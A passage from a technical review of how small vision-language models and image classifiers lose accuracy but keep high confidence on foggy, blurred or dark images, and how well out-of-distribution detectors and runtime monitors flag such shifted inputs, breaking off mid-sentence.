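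The researchers added fog to 1,000 COCO photographs, halving the visibility in steps from 250 m to 1.95 m. They then drew a red box around one object in each photograph, on top of the fog so that the box stayed visible, and asked the model to name the object from four options. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-2B. The last row comes from a second prompt with a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide".

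| | Clear | 62.5 m | 15.6 m | 7.8 m | 1.95 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 97% | 74% | 38% | 25% |
| Average internal confidence | 100% | 99% | 91% | 82% | 81% |
| Average stated confidence | 95% | 95% | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| Chose "I cannot tell" | 1% | 8% | 44% | 85% | 93% |

At 1.95 m the model's accuracy was near chance, but its internal confidence was 56 points higher. Three of the other models also had internal confidence between 68% and 84% when their accuracy was near chance. The fifth, SmolVLM2, became less confident as its accuracy fell, but it was underconfident even on clear photographs, where its confidence was 70% and its accuracy 85%. A simulation of murky water gave much the same results.

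Fauzan and Surya compare the visibilities at which accuracy and confidence fall halfway to chance. Accuracy fell halfway at 12–16 m. The confidence of the four overconfident models had not fallen halfway even at 1.95 m, so Fauzan and Surya conclude that confidence lags behind accuracy by a factor of at least 6.2 in visibility.

This overstates the delay in warning, because the models' confidence never falls to 25%, even without an image. Given a uniform grey picture instead of the photograph, Qwen3-VL-2B still had an average confidence of 82%. If 82% is treated as the minimum, its confidence has fallen halfway at about 15.6 m, slightly before its accuracy has. The same calculation for the other three models gives roughly 14–17 m. The models' confidence responds to fog at about the right time, but its range is so narrow and high that it is misleading as a probability.

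The study estimates that the five severities of fog in ImageNet-C correspond to a typical visibility of 55–110 m, although the figure varies widely between photographs. At those severities, all five models stayed within about 5 points of their accuracy on clear images, so a calibration test that used only that fog would have missed the collapse.

### Do wrong answers have lower confidence?

Average confidence cannot identify which answers are wrong. For that, a system must be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, July 2026) compared how well stated and internal confidence separate wrong answers from right ones. It is a small study by one independent researcher, and the paper names no journal or conference.

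Ferdous asked two models with about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, to choose the dish shown in each of 100 food photographs from four options. He degraded the photographs in six ways, including compression, glare and low light, at three strengths each. Including the clean photographs, this made 19 conditions and 3,800 predictions. The table shows how well each kind of confidence ranked Qwen2-VL-2B's right answers above its wrong ones.

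| Condition | Wrong answers in about 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong resampling | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Ferdous concludes that the model's internal confidence can be used to detect its errors, while its stated confidence cannot. The results consistently point that way, but most of the scores are based on very few errors. The clean AUROC of 0.92 is based on a single wrong answer, which had lower confidence than 92% of the right ones. The evidence for glare is somewhat better, with 13 errors. For SmolVLM, the internal AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.96, and several values were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

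In severe low light, internal confidence was no longer a useful guide to accuracy for either model. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell by 77 points from the clean photographs, while its average internal confidence fell by about 6 points. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, but its confidence fell only from 94% to 84%, and its AUROC was 0.54, close to the chance level of 0.5. Ferdous did not test people on the dark photographs, so some of the images may have been unrecognisable to anyone.

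Fauzan and Surya found the same pattern in fog, using ten times as many photographs. Qwen3-VL-2B's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.98 at 62.5 m visibility and 0.89 at 15.6 m, but fell to 0.53 at 1.95 m. The 15.6 m result is the most useful because about a quarter of the answers were already wrong at that distance. InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B scored 0.83 and 0.86 at that distance.

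Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, compared individual answers on clean and corrupted versions of each image. They tested 13 VLMs on 849 multiple-choice questions, using 19 corruptions at five severities. They chose the questions from a pool of 4,000 partly because corruption changed three small models' answers to them, so the results describe how answers fail but not how often.

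The gap between a model's confidence and its correctness on each answer is |r − p|, where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the model's confidence. About 23% of the answers that were right on clean images became wrong under corruption, and the gap for these answers grew by 0.679 on average. The gap was 1 − p on the clean image and p on the corrupted one, so the two confidences add up to 1.679 on average. The first cannot exceed 1, so the models' average confidence in their new, wrong answers was at least 67.9%.

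The models' probabilities gave some warning of errors. Sui and colleagues measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the options, on a scale from 0 to 1. This value rose by 0.106 when a right answer became wrong, compared with 0.029 when it stayed right. But they calculated the change by comparing two versions of the same image, and a deployed system has no clean copy to compare against. They also caution that these probabilities are not comparable between model families, so averages over all 13 models are only a rough guide.

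### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence is often the only kind available, because providers of closed models may not release internal probabilities. In Ferdous's study, Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions, including the one where it was 22% accurate. SmolVLM gave a usable number in only one of 15 attempts, so Ferdous could not test its stated confidence.

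Temperature scaling did not solve the problem. Qwen2-VL-2B had about 90% confidence on clean photographs while being right 99% of the time, so the best correction raised its confidence. This reduced the ECE from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean photographs but increased it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light. This is a more extreme form of the failure that Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019, because the correction made the model more confident where it was wrong.

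Mentioning image quality in the prompt did not help either. Fauzan and Surya asked two models to "give a low number" if the image was too unclear to be sure. At a visibility of 1.95 m, average confidence was 96% for Qwen3-VL-2B, higher than with the original wording, and 90% for InternVL3.5-2B.

There were two exceptions, in which stated confidence fell as the image degraded. The stated confidence of Qwen3-VL-4B, the largest of the three Qwen and InternVL models in the study, fell from 95% on clear photographs to 61% in the thickest fog, while its internal confidence stayed at 84%. InternVL3.5-2B's stated confidence fell from 94% to 40% on yes-or-no questions, but hardly moved when the model had to choose between four objects. Two cases are too few to predict when stated confidence will fall.

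The evidence on larger models comes from systems that are now several generations old. Ferdous describes an experiment by Borszukovszki and colleagues (2025) that tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus under noise, blur and compression. The ECE of the models' stated confidence rose as the corruption became more severe, and they were overconfident throughout. Calibration was better where models declined to answer more often.

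### Offering a way to decline

As the fog table shows, Qwen3-VL-2B could reject most unreadable images when the prompt offered that option. At 7.8 m visibility, it and the other three overconfident models chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85–97% of the photographs, compared with 1–4% of clear photographs. As the fog thickened, the models began choosing this answer more often at about the same visibility as their accuracy fell, or slightly earlier.

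The result depends heavily on the prompt. When the option was "I don't know", Qwen3-VL-2B chose it for only 53% of photographs at 7.8 m, although two of the models behaved about the same with either wording. SmolVLM2 chose the longer version for 96% of clear photographs, so that response is useless as a warning from this model. The type of question mattered even more. When the question was "Is the object inside the red box a car?" (or another object), the four models declined at most 10% of the time at 7.8 m. At 1.95 m they answered "no" to almost everything, and the Qwen and InternVL models did so with an internal confidence of at least 92%.

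At 15.6 m, Qwen3-VL-2B must also have rejected many images that it could have identified. It declined 44% of the questions, but only 26% of its answers were wrong when it had to choose.

In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) tested whether models decline to answer when their inputs contradict each other. Each of the 255 basic questions came with a video, a sound recording and a text about the same thing, such as a barking dog. They replaced one, two or all three with material about something else, and ran the test with both real and computer-generated media, for 4,080 cases in total. People judged that one unaltered input was nearly always enough to answer, and that declining was right in about 98% of the cases where all three had changed.

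The ten models declined to answer too often when two inputs were replaced and too rarely when all three were. In the computer-generated set, they declined an average of 24% of the questions in the first case, compared with 1% for people. In the second case they declined 52%, with individual rates from 15% to 81%. The models' confidence changed little. Gemini 2.5's confidence fell from 99.7% to 96.9%, while its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 60%.

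Step-by-step reasoning made the models' confidence less informative. When prompted to reason this way, six of the eight models with available probabilities had confidence at or near 100% in every condition, even with all three inputs replaced. One likely reason is that the written reasoning ends in a conclusion, which makes the final letter almost certain whether or not the conclusion is correct. The letter's probability would then no longer reflect doubt about the image.

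Al Nazi and colleagues report that reasoning brought eight of the ten models closer to people's rate of declining. On the computer-generated set, though, it improved the average only for questions that people would have answered. With two inputs replaced, unnecessary refusals fell from 24% to 19%. With all three replaced, the models should have declined almost every question, but reasoning lowered the share they declined from 52% to 45%.

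The benchmark replaces whole inputs and includes no blur or fog, so it is only indirect evidence about degraded images. A system that combines a camera with other sources could encounter a similar conflict, such as a scan paired with another patient's written record.

### Single images and long sequences

A model's own confidence is most useful under mild or moderate degradation, when most answers are still right and the wrong ones tend to have lower confidence. Under severe degradation, nearly every answer is a guess, so rejecting them all matters more than ranking them. Using confidence to reject them requires it to be distinctly lower on degraded images than on clear ones.

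A model's confidence is often an unreliable guide to whether its answer for a single image is right. Fauzan and Surya pooled the answers at visibilities of 15.6 m and below, in fog and under water. Qwen3-VL-2B was at least 90% confident in about half of them, but only 45% of those confident answers were right. Its accuracy on all the pooled images was about 36%, so selecting the confident answers improved it by only nine points. InternVL3.5-2B was at least 90% confident in only about a fifth of its answers, but half of those were wrong.

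If a camera stays in fog for several minutes, a drop in average confidence from nearly 100% to about 82% would be easy to notice over hundreds of images, even though one image at 82% proves little. In Ferdous's severe low light, the drop was only about 6 points, which a monitor set to ignore ordinary variation could miss. The two studies calculate internal confidence differently, which may explain part of the contrast. Fauzan and Surya used the probability of the first word fragment of the answer, whereas Ferdous averaged over all the fragments, including later ones that often have probabilities near 100% once the model has begun a word.

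Both studies recommend checking image quality before the VLM answers instead of relying on the model's confidence afterwards, but neither tested such a check.

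## How well do detectors recognise naturally shifted images?

An overconfident model can still support a useful detector, because a detector only needs a score that separates shifted images from ordinary ones. Researchers have built such scores from a classifier's outputs, from its internal features, and from the match between an image and text. They have tested these scores mostly on unfamiliar objects, and much less on fog, blur or new cameras.

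### Four scores and what they measure

The simplest score is the model's confidence, or maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016. For logits z(1) to z(K), it is

MSP(x) = max over k of e^z(k) / (e^z(1) + … + e^z(K)).

A low value means that another familiar class is a serious rival to the model's answer.

The energy score, from 2020, uses the same logits without dividing by their total:

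E(x) = −log(e^z(1) + … + e^z(K)).

Higher energy means a more unusual image. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier gives one photograph logits of 6 and 3 and another logits of 2 and −1. The difference is 3 in both cases, so MSP is 95% for both. Their energies differ, at −6.05 and −2.05, because the second photograph produced weaker evidence for either animal.

The Mahalanobis distance, which researchers adapted for this purpose in 2018, uses features instead of logits. Let h(x) be the list of values in the layer just before the logits. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the procedure. Developers compute the average features μ(c) of the training images in each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

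M(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ(c)) Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ(c))ᵀ.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ puts deviations on a common scale. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10 within each class. An image 3 units from the "dog" average in the first feature has a distance of 9, while one 3 units away in the second has a distance of 0.09.

Image-text matching relies on a vision-language model such as CLIP. If s(k) is the similarity between an image and the name of class k, the probability of that name is

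p(k) = e^(s(k)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(s(j)/τ),

where τ is a small constant. The developers can add names that the classifier has no label for, and use the total probability of those names as the score. Suppose that a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.25 to "dog", 0.20 to "cat" and 0.28 to "fox", with τ = 0.01. With only the first two names, the answer is "dog" with 99% probability. With "fox" on the list, 95% of the probability goes to "fox" and the detector flags the image. The developers need no pictures of foxes, but they do have to think of foxes.

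### Tests on unfamiliar classes

Detectors are usually tested using scores from a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ImageNet's validation images count as in-distribution, and photographs from another collection, such as the plants and animals in iNaturalist, count as out-of-distribution.

A detector may achieve a high AUROC on this test because it responds to the new classes or to incidental differences in lighting, framing or resolution between the collections. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built a dataset to separate these explanations in *ImageNet-OOD* (2023). They chose unfamiliar classes by hand from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet, so that the new images differ from the ordinary ones in little but class. They used ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and a set of sketches as covariate shifts. Many modern detectors responded more to covariate shift than to new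 classes, and many of their reported improvements disappeared on the new dataset.

This finding is mildly encouraging for detecting fog, because the detectors react to changes in appearance. But we can't tell from a score on unfamiliar classes how strongly they react to any particular change. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) notes that testing only on new classes limits the use of detectors where other shifts can occur.

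Results can vary widely even among sets of unfamiliar classes. ImageNet-O, the companion to ImageNet-A, contains images selected because a ResNet-50 confidently assigned them to one of its own classes. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) reports that a ResNet-50 with MSP had an AUROC of 0.88 on iNaturalist but 0.29 on ImageNet-O. A value below 0.5 means that the detector usually ranked the unfamiliar image as the more ordinary one, which is expected given how the images were selected. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.63 on iNaturalist and 0.84 on ImageNet-O, so a developer who used only one of these test sets would choose a different detector depending on which it was.

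### Blur, noise, snow and brightness

Guille-Escuret and colleagues built a benchmark called BROAD to test detectors on more than unfamiliar classes. Its twelve datasets cover unfamiliar classes, adversarial attacks, computer-generated pictures, simulated corruptions, and photographs of several familiar objects at once. The corruptions are four from ImageNet-C, all at the highest severity. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). The detector labelled "all layers" averages the Mahalanobis distances from every layer of the network.

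| Network and score | iNaturalist | Blur | Noise | Snow | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MSP | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50, energy | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.61 | 0.93 | >0.99 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| ViT, MSP | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
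| ViT, energy | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ViT, Mahalanobis, last layer | >0.99 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| ViT, Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.90 | >0.99 | >0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Several of these detectors recognise severe blur, noise and snow well. The best choice for the ViT depends on the shift. Using the last layer alone detects unfamiliar species almost perfectly, but averaging over all layers works much better on blur and brightness. One likely reason is that early layers respond to edges and fine texture, which blur removes, while training makes the last layer insensitive to such changes. Both versions of the Mahalanobis distance add only about 20% to the time the network takes to process an image.

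These corruptions are strong enough to sharply reduce the classifier's accuracy too. The ResNet-50 is 74% accurate on clean images, but only 15% on blurred ones, 6% on noisy ones and 16% on snowy ones. It is still 56% accurate on images with altered brightness, where the best AUROC in the table for this network is 0.76. Detection therefore works best on the corruptions that reduce accuracy most. BROAD contains no milder versions of these corruptions, so it does not show how strong blur or snow must be before the detectors begin to respond.

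AUROC also makes detection look easier than it is at a practical threshold. Suppose the scores of ordinary and shifted images are normally distributed with the same spread, and the developer accepts false alarms on 5% of ordinary images. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 then catches about 75% of the shifted images, and one with an AUROC of 0.70 catches only about 18%.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues also measured how well the scores separate shifted images that the model got wrong from clean images that it got right. For the ResNet-50 with MSP, this restriction raises the AUROC for altered brightness from 0.70 to 0.93, so much of the apparent weakness on brightness comes from images that the model classified correctly. But the comparison leaves out shifted images that the model got right and clean images that it got wrong, which are the hardest cases. A deployed detector would receive those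 too, so 0.93 is probably optimistic.

The benchmark contains one small test on unaltered photographs of familiar objects. As a control for their images with several objects, Guille-Escuret and colleagues took 2,000 photographs from COCO, each showing only one of 17 classes that ImageNet also has, such as bananas or umbrellas. MSP separated these photographs from ImageNet's own images of the same classes with an AUROC of only 0.53 on both networks. The highest AUROC among the 17 existing scores they tried was 0.61 on the ViT and 0.59 on the ResNet-50, so the detectors barely distinguished the two collections. The researchers did not report the networks' accuracy on the COCO photographs, so this result could be harmless. But if the networks lost as much accuracy on them as earlier models did on other new collections, the detectors would have given almost no warning.

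No existing score did well on all five kinds of shift, so the researchers combined several. They fitted a probability distribution to the scores of ordinary images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and flagged any image whose combination of scores was improbable. This can catch an image whose individual scores all look normal but rarely occur together. For the ViT, the combination averaged an AUROC of 0.84 over the five kinds of shift, compared with 0.78 for the best single score. The full version takes more than eleven times as long as the classifier alone, while a faster one takes 25% longer and reaches 0.83. A single score did better on blur and weather, however. Averaged over the four corruptions, the Mahalanobis distance over all layers scored 0.96 and the full combination 0.93.

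### When shifted images count as ordinary

BROAD rewards a detector for flagging a foggy image of a dog, whereas a full-spectrum test penalises it because only unfamiliar classes count as out-of-distribution. The full-spectrum test is meant to favour systems that cope with harmless changes and flag new objects.

The ten scored photographs from the start of the report show how this affects the AUROC. If the shifted pets are left out and only the fox and the airplane count as out-of-distribution, the airplane outranks all six ordinary images and the fox outranks three, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. A full-spectrum test adds the foggy dog and the blurred cat to the ordinary images. The airplane outranks all eight, but the fox still outranks only three because both shifted pets score higher than it does. The AUROC falls to 11/16, or 0.69, although the detector and its scores have not changed.

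*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard platform for comparing detectors, includes such a test and reports that it is a significant challenge for every current approach. The results from BROAD suggest why. For the ViT, the Mahalanobis distance over all layers separates clean images from blurred ones even better than from images of unfamiliar species. In a full-spectrum test with equally blurred images, it would probably rank many blurred photographs of familiar objects as more anomalous than images of unfamiliar species.

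*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* introduces a full-spectrum test for detectors built on VLMs, on the grounds that recent methods all score too high on conventional benchmarks to be told apart.

### The argument that classifiers measure the wrong thing

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot solve the underlying problem. A detector should estimate whether an image comes from a different distribution, but a classifier's logits measure how uncertain it is between familiar labels, and its features measure how far an image is from familiar images in the respects the classifier learned to use. These quantities often correlate with being out-of-distribution, but they are not the same as it.

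The simplest experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. The network was 95% accurate, but the Mahalanobis distance detected pictures of dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Telling cats from trucks and airplanes does not require any feature that distinguishes a cat from a dog, so the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. In a similar experiment, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks.

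A network with 1,000 classes has to learn many more features, so Li and colleagues also estimated how much of the problem remains for four ImageNet networks. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate ordinary from out-of-distribution features using labelled examples of both, which no real detector has in advance. They therefore treat the oracle's performance as the upper limit for any feature-based detector, and the gap between its AUROC and 1 as error that no scoring rule can remove. Even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder datasets, including ImageNet-OOD.

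The oracle is a weaker limit than claimed. It draws a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate images that a flat one cannot. It also uses only the last layer before the logits. In BROAD, earlier layers contained much information about blur and brightness that the last layer had mostly lost. The experiment is good evidence that the last layer often lacks the information needed to recognise new classes, but it does not show that the whole network lacks it. None of its three datasets consists of familiar objects in bad conditions.

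Irrelevant features may prevent a detector from using the useful ones. Li and colleagues reduced the features to their 32, 64, 128 or 256 main directions of variation, calculated from ordinary and out-of-distribution images together, and kept whichever number gave the best AUROC. This improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions differed between datasets. With one ViT, the directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on iNaturalist and on a collection of textures. Developers cannot choose the directions this way unless they know what the unusual images will look like.

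Choosing directions from training images alone can still help. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that keeping only the main directions of variation in the training features improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks. Even with this improvement, the method was not among the best detectors.

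### Ambiguous images and confident mistakes

Scores based on logits can also fail when a familiar image is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a model can reasonably be uncertain about the label even though the image comes from the training distribution. Li and colleagues found that models were much less certain about these photographs than about other ordinary ones. The AUROC for separating them from the unfamiliar classes of ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. BROAD treats photographs with several objects as cases that a detector should flag, so flagging one counts as correct there but as an error in Li and colleagues' study.

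Some unfamiliar images have the opposite problem and don't make the network less confident. Li and colleagues found that all the logit-based scores they tried performed close to chance on pictures of striped textures. They also tested MSP on 14 networks, with a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. MSP also accepted 66.5% of the out-of-distribution images, averaged over the networks and three datasets. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-OOD, it accepted 77%.

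Detectors can avoid confusing ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured how well three detectors separate unfamiliar classes from ordinary images that the model got right and from those it got wrong.

| Score | AUROC against correctly classified images | AUROC against misclassified images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.68 |
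| KNN | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.90 | 0.90 |

KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space, and GRAM compares feature statistics at many layers with their values on training images. MSP performed much worse when the ordinary images were difficult, as Li and colleagues would predict, but GRAM was unaffected. However, GRAM was no better than chance at finding the model's mistakes on ordinary images, with an AUROC of 0.50, whereas MSP reached 0.85. A system that needs to detect both shifted images and mistakes on ordinary ones may therefore need two scores.

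### Models of the images themselves

A generative model estimates how probable each image is under the training distribution, without using labels. Li and colleagues show that flagging improbable images does not avoid the problem, even for one-dimensional data.

Suppose ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, unusual ones follow a normal distribution with mean 2, and both have variance 1. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs scores each input by its distance from 0. It ranks an unusual input y above an ordinary input x when y² > x², or (y − x)(y + x) > 0. The two factors are independent, and each is positive with probability Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. Their product is positive when they have the same sign, so the AUROC is 0.92² + 0.08², or about 0.86. A very bad model that puts the mean of the ordinary inputs far below 0 scores larger values as more unusual. This is the best possible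 ranking here, and its AUROC is 0.92. Detection depends on how probable an input is under both the ordinary and the unusual distributions, and a model of ordinary images contains no information about the unusual one.

The same thing happened with real features. Detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved as Li and colleagues deliberately made their model of ResNet-50 features less accurate. A modern image generator trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting iNaturalist photographs but did badly on textures, which it could reconstruct accurately without having seen any in training.

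### Large pretrained networks

Fort and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that detection can improve greatly. They studied a difficult near shift, in which CIFAR-100's classes are familiar and CIFAR-10's are unfamiliar. The best previous AUROC was about 0.85. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 reached 0.96 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.92 with MSP. The researchers scored about 0.96 when they tried the task themselves, though they do not claim this is the best a person can do.

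The gain seems to depend on the type of network and the use of labels, not on pretraining alone. A ResNet-based network with the same pretraining data scored only 0.82, and a larger one scored 0.90. A ViT pretrained without labels scored 0.89, while one pretrained with labels scored 0.93 when the researchers stopped its training early to make the two models' accuracy similar.

A network's pretraining data may also include the classes that are meant to be unfamiliar. Li and colleagues observed a sudden jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images. Part of the gain may therefore come from exposure to the test images during pretraining, as with web-scale training and ImageNet-C.

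Li and colleagues accept that pretraining generally helps, but argue that it helps slowly. Their largest network, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on web images, still had more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD that the oracle could not remove. The best of six detectors remained below the oracle as the networks grew. Detection was better with the DINOv2 network than with the ResNet-50, but still far from reliable. With MSP and the 95% threshold, the DINOv2 network accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD images, compared with 77% for the ResNet-50.

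Ensembles had the best calibration under strong corruption in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, but they may gain less from additional data. They rely on disagreement between their members, which arises because limited data leaves several solutions open. Li and colleagues point out that with unlimited ordinary data the disagreement would vanish, although unfamiliar objects would still exist. In a small three-class experiment with a related Bayesian method, detection got worse as the training set grew. This argument identifies a limit of the method, but no developer has unlimited data, so ensembles may still be useful at present sizes.

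### Training on outliers

Another approach, called outlier exposure, shows the network examples of unusual images during training. The network learns to label ordinary images correctly and to spread its probabilities evenly over all classes for the outliers. Its loss is

L = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over ordinary images + α · average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over outliers,

where ℓ is the usual penalty for wrong probabilities, u gives every class the same probability, and α sets the weight of the outliers.

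Fort and colleagues used a variant that needs very few outliers. They kept the pretrained ViT, trained a simple classifier on its features with the outlier classes as additional labels, and scored each image by the total probability of the ordinary classes. One example from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes raised the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.987, and ten examples of each raised it to 0.995. They intended the method for developers who collect a handful of known outliers, or who retrain a system each time a new one appears.

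However, the test outliers came from the same ten classes as the examples. Li and colleagues tested outliers from different classes. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar because they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training on example outliers is therefore safer for a pet-door company, which could include foxes and raccoons, than for a car maker, which cannot list everything that might appear on a road.

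Outlier exposure can also make a network less accurate on naturally shifted images. Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outliers. The second was better at detecting most unfamiliar classes, but it was less accurate on ordinary images, and its accuracy on familiar objects with covariate shift dropped by more than 10%. Training a network to be uncertain about many kinds of strange images apparently makes it worse at recognising a dog in unusual conditions. A developer who adds outlier exposure should therefore retest accuracy on shifted images as well as detection.

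### Names in place of images

Fort and colleagues also tested CLIP without any training images from CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10. Given the class names of both datasets, it reached an AUROC of 0.948, well above the previous best of 0.85. It reached at least 0.996 on images of house numbers, which are a far shift.

Much of the method's success depended on the names, which the researchers took from the dataset they were trying to detect. This limits the method in the same way as outlier exposure, although a list of 10,000 names is far easier to collect than photographs of 10,000 objects. Class names also help little with natural shifts. A dog in fog probably still matches "dog" better than "fox", so a longer list of animals would not flag the image. Developers could add descriptions of conditions, such as "a photo taken in thick fog", but Fort and colleagues tested names of objects.

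CLIP's pretraining alone is not enough for reliable detection. Li and colleagues included a large CLIP-pretrained network among their 14 networks and scored it with MSP instead of a list of outlier names. At the 95% threshold, it accepted 69% of the images in ImageNet-OOD as ordinary.

### Why rankings of detectors change

Most researchers compare detectors on one or two standard networks, but the best detector often changes when the network does. Krumpl and colleagues measured how often this happens by testing 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50. The versions had the same design and were all trained on ImageNet, but each with a different training recipe. The tests used eight collections of unfamiliar images, including artificial images meant to imitate faults such as sensor failure.

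The average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50 recipe, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation above this level was only −0.08, so the decline is weak, but there was no sign of the further improvement that many developers assume comes with higher accuracy. Some modern recipes, such as MixUp and CutMix, blend or splice training images to improve accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues found that these recipes also compress the network's features and narrow the range of its largest logits, which makes ordinary and unfamiliar images harder to separate. But *OpenOOD v1.5* reports that data augmentation helps detection, so the effect probably depends on the type of augmentation and on the detector.

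An analysis of variance supports that interpretation. The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of recipe and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than either did separately. SCALE, which adjusts the network's internal activations before scoring them, had the best average rank but varied widely between recipes. Its scores were highest or nearly highest on the original recipe, on which its designers had probably developed it. GRAM ranked second and was much steadier, losing less than two points on average when the recipe changed. For networks with heavily modified training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend steady methods like GRAM, or a separate test on the specific network.

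Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on smaller datasets, varying the training, the network and the distance of the shift. They sorted the unfamiliar images into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training images in CLIP's feature space.

| What the score has to find | Best scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network | Best scores on a fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
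| Errors on ordinary images | Softmax probabilities | Softmax probabilities |
| Near shifts | Energy and the largest logit | No single type |
| Far shifts | Distances to class averages and boundaries | Mostly parts of the features that the training images' main directions cannot reproduce |

The first row agrees with Krumpl and colleagues' results for MSP, and means that the best score for catching ordinary mistakes is seldom the best for catching unfamiliar objects. Neither study tested familiar objects in bad weather or photographed with a new camera, so their rankings may not apply there. In BROAD, at least, different scores did best on unfamiliar species and on blur.

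If the best detector depends on the network, developers would like to choose it without first collecting unusual images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict a shortlist of detectors from how tightly a network's training features cluster by class. They fitted the prediction on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks, where the best detector on the shortlist had 55–80% less excess error than the best fixed detector. Part of that gain comes from counting only the best detector on each shortlist, which contained about eight of the 22 detectors. Random shortlists of the same size cut the excess error by roughly 30–60%. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned ViTs, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones.

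## What should trigger an alarm, and what should the system do then?

Researchers disagree about what a detector should find, which is one reason the best detector in one test can be mediocre in another. An alarm could go off for any shifted image, any image of an unknown class, or any image the model will get wrong. These targets overlap, but a perfect detector for one would still make mistakes when judged by another.

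### Shifts, unknown classes and errors

To show where the targets differ, the table sorts five of the cat-and-dog classifier's ten scored photographs by whether the image is shifted and whether the model answered correctly. For each photograph, it lists the targets under which the system should raise an alarm.

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | Cat on a sofa: no alarm | Cat behind a curtain: error |
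| Shifted | Dog in fog: shift | Blurred cat: shift, error. Fox: shift, unknown class, error |

Across the ten photographs, a perfect shift detector would remove three of the four errors, missing the cat behind the curtain, but it would also discard the correct answer for the dog in fog. A perfect detector of unknown classes would flag only the fox and the airplane, and miss the other two errors. A perfect error detector would remove all four errors and nothing else.

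A deployed system cannot check whether an answer is right, so it cannot detect errors directly, even though they seem the obvious target. It can only compute a score, such as the model's confidence, and the same scores can be used for all three targets. In practice, the dispute is about how developers should compare detectors and where they should set the threshold.

### Judging monitors by the errors they remove

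A runtime monitor is a component that checks a model's inputs or answers during use and rejects those it considers unsafe. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge monitors by the wrong answers they remove. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it answers correctly,

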